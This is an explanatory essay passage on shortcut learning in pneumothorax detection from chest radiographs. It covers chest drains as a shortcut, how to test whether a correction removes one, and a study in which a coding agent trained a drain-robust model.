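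Doctors insert a chest drain after they have diagnosed a pneumothorax, so a model that relies on drains may miss patients whose condition nobody has noticed yet. A detector is most useful for those patients, but they may be a minority of the pneumothorax cases in a test set. The average score is a fair basis for choosing a model only if the test patients resemble those on whom doctors would use it. A shortcut can also stop working later, for example when the hospital replaces its scanners.

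### What a sound claim of removal reports

A correction that targets a named concept, such as a chest drain or a scanner marker, is easier to test than a general invariance method, because researchers can record the concept for each patient and edit it in the image. But it addresses only that concept, so a network that has stopped using drains may still lose accuracy at a new hospital because of different scanners, patients or labelling rules. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether the network relies on the concept and whether it stays accurate at new hospitals.

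A test of transfer should compare the corrected model with an ERM baseline that had the same pretraining, augmentation, sampling and tuning effort. An oracle model helps show whether ERM lost anything that a correction could restore, but the corrected model doesn't have to match the oracle.

Testing at several held-out hospitals, rather than one, can help distinguish shortcut removal from better augmentation. In the marker example, the effect of removal rises from −15 to +65 points as the marker becomes less reliable, while better augmentation would more likely raise accuracy by a similar amount at every hospital. To make this comparison, researchers have to report how strongly the shortcut predicts the label at each hospital. For drains, they can count how many patients with and without a pneumothorax have one.

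Finding less visible shortcuts requires a detector. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detector's output also separates COVID-19 images from the others in a dataset, that property can serve as a shortcut there. The sharpness and contrast detectors both separated the images in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

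Each score also needs an interval, because a real effect can easily be indistinguishable from zero. At a hospital where the marker agrees with the label in 70% of cases, removing the marker raises the score by five points. If errors from the marker and the finding are independent, a test on 500 patients gives a 95% interval for that gain of about −0.5 to 10.5 points, which includes zero.

To test whether a network depends on a shortcut, researchers should report results separately for cases with and without it, but AUROC within each group is the wrong measure. A network that adds a fixed amount to the score of every patient with a drain still ranks the patients without drains in the same order, so its AUROC among them doesn't change. The misaligned comparison that Kina and Petersen used does reveal the dependence, as do the sensitivity and false alarm rate in each group at a fixed threshold.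 If the suspected shortcut is the hospital itself, researchers can resample the test patients so that its link with disease disappears or reverses, as *MIMM-X* (Fay, 2025) did with patients' sex.

Even these comparisons leave some doubt, because patients with drains differ from other patients in more than the drain. They may be sicker, for instance, and more often lying down. Adding a drain to an image or erasing one isolates the drain's effect. If the predictions don't depend on the drain, they should hardly change.

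The edits also need checking. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026), blinded readers judged 93% of the new editor's changes to radiographs valid, compared with 82% for another editor, RadEdit. Both editors were adding or removing medical findings, so an editor that erases drains would need its own assessment. If erasing a drain also blurred the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung, the score would fall because the edit had obscured a sign of the collapse. Edits of the same size elsewhere in the image, like DeGrave and colleagues' random patches, are a useful control.

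Image editors can also supply training data. *RoentMod* (2025) adds medical findings to real radiographs. In external testing, a network trained on both edited and real images did better on five of six findings than one trained on the same real images alone. But a network trained this way might learn to ignore traces the editor leaves, so a test of its dependence on shortcuts should use a different editor.

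### A chest-drain correction tested on several cohorts

Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, report a correction for chest drains that meets several of these requirements. They tested whether clinicians could develop models by giving plain-language instructions to a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs the training code. One of the 12 tasks was to detect pneumothorax without being misled by drains. The agent, which had no access to the test data, made one change at a time for up to 30 rounds and kept only changes that improved a fixed validation score.

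The researchers measured reliance on drains with a partial correlation, presumably between the presence of a drain and the model's score, with the diagnosis held fixed. The correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.07, which is good evidence that the predictions came to depend much less on drains, though it is still an association and not a test of how the score changes when an image is edited.

The agent also wrote guidance for users, which reports some results separately for images with and without a drain. The share of false alarms that occurred on images with a drain fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains had no influence. If 16% of the images without a pneumothorax show a drain, a false alarm was originally about 3.5 times as likely on an image with a drain as on one without, and about 1.2 times as likely after the correction.

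The model detects 68% of pneumothoraces on images without a drain but only 55% on images with one. The drain may have already removed much of the trapped air, leaving a smaller pneumothorax that is harder to see. This is more likely than an overcorrection that makes the model lower its score when it detects a drain. Overcorrection would also make false alarms rarer on images with drains, but they are slightly more common. According to the guidance, the model has not been validated for patients who already have a drain.

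These figures also give a rough idea of the shortcut's strength. Overall sensitivity is about 60%, which implies that about six in ten pneumothorax images show a drain. A rule that predicted pneumothorax from the drain alone would then have an AUROC of about 0.73. At a hospital with the same pattern, removing the shortcut could easily lower the model's overall AUROC, even if the model became more useful for undiagnosed patients.

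In five external cohorts, the model located the collapsed lung better than medical foundation models did. However, attention to the affected area is an imperfect sign of good generalization. *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization* (2022), which also studied pneumothorax, found that using well-chosen regions outside the abnormality can improve results on new populations.

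AUROC on images without drains improved in every cohort, although Zhao and colleagues' bootstrap intervals leave out variation between training runs. This improvement may be the most useful result for clinicians, because patients without drains may still need treatment.

The score on patients without drains does not measure shortcut removal, because a model that only stopped using drains would rank those patients as before. The network must also have become better at recognizing the pneumothorax itself. Training it not to rely on drains may have made it learn the medical signs, or the agent's other changes may have helped. Comparing it with a network tuned for the same 30 rounds without the instruction about drains would distinguish these explanations.
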